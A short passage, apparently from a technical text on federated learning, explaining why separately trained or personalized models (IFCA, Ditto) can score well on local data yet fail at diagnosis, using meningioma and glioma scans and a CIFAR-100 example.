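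Separate models can defeat the purpose of training. In the FeTS++ classification task, a model for the two meningioma-only sites could label every scan "meningioma" and be right about all their past patients. It would be useless for diagnosis, because only the other sites have the scans needed to learn to recognize a glioma. The CIFAR-100 results with two classes per client have the same weakness. Clients that trained alone reached 92.7% because each client's test images came from the same two classes as its training images.

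New clients are a further difficulty. A hospital that joins an IFCA federation later can choose a cluster by testing every model on its own labelled scans, but with only a few scans it may choose wrongly. With Ditto, it has to use the shared model until it has trained its own. A patient with a meningioma may also go to a hospital that has only recorded gliomas. That hospital's personal model may not recognise the tumour, so the patient's diagnosis depends on how much weight the sites with meningioma data had in training a shared model.
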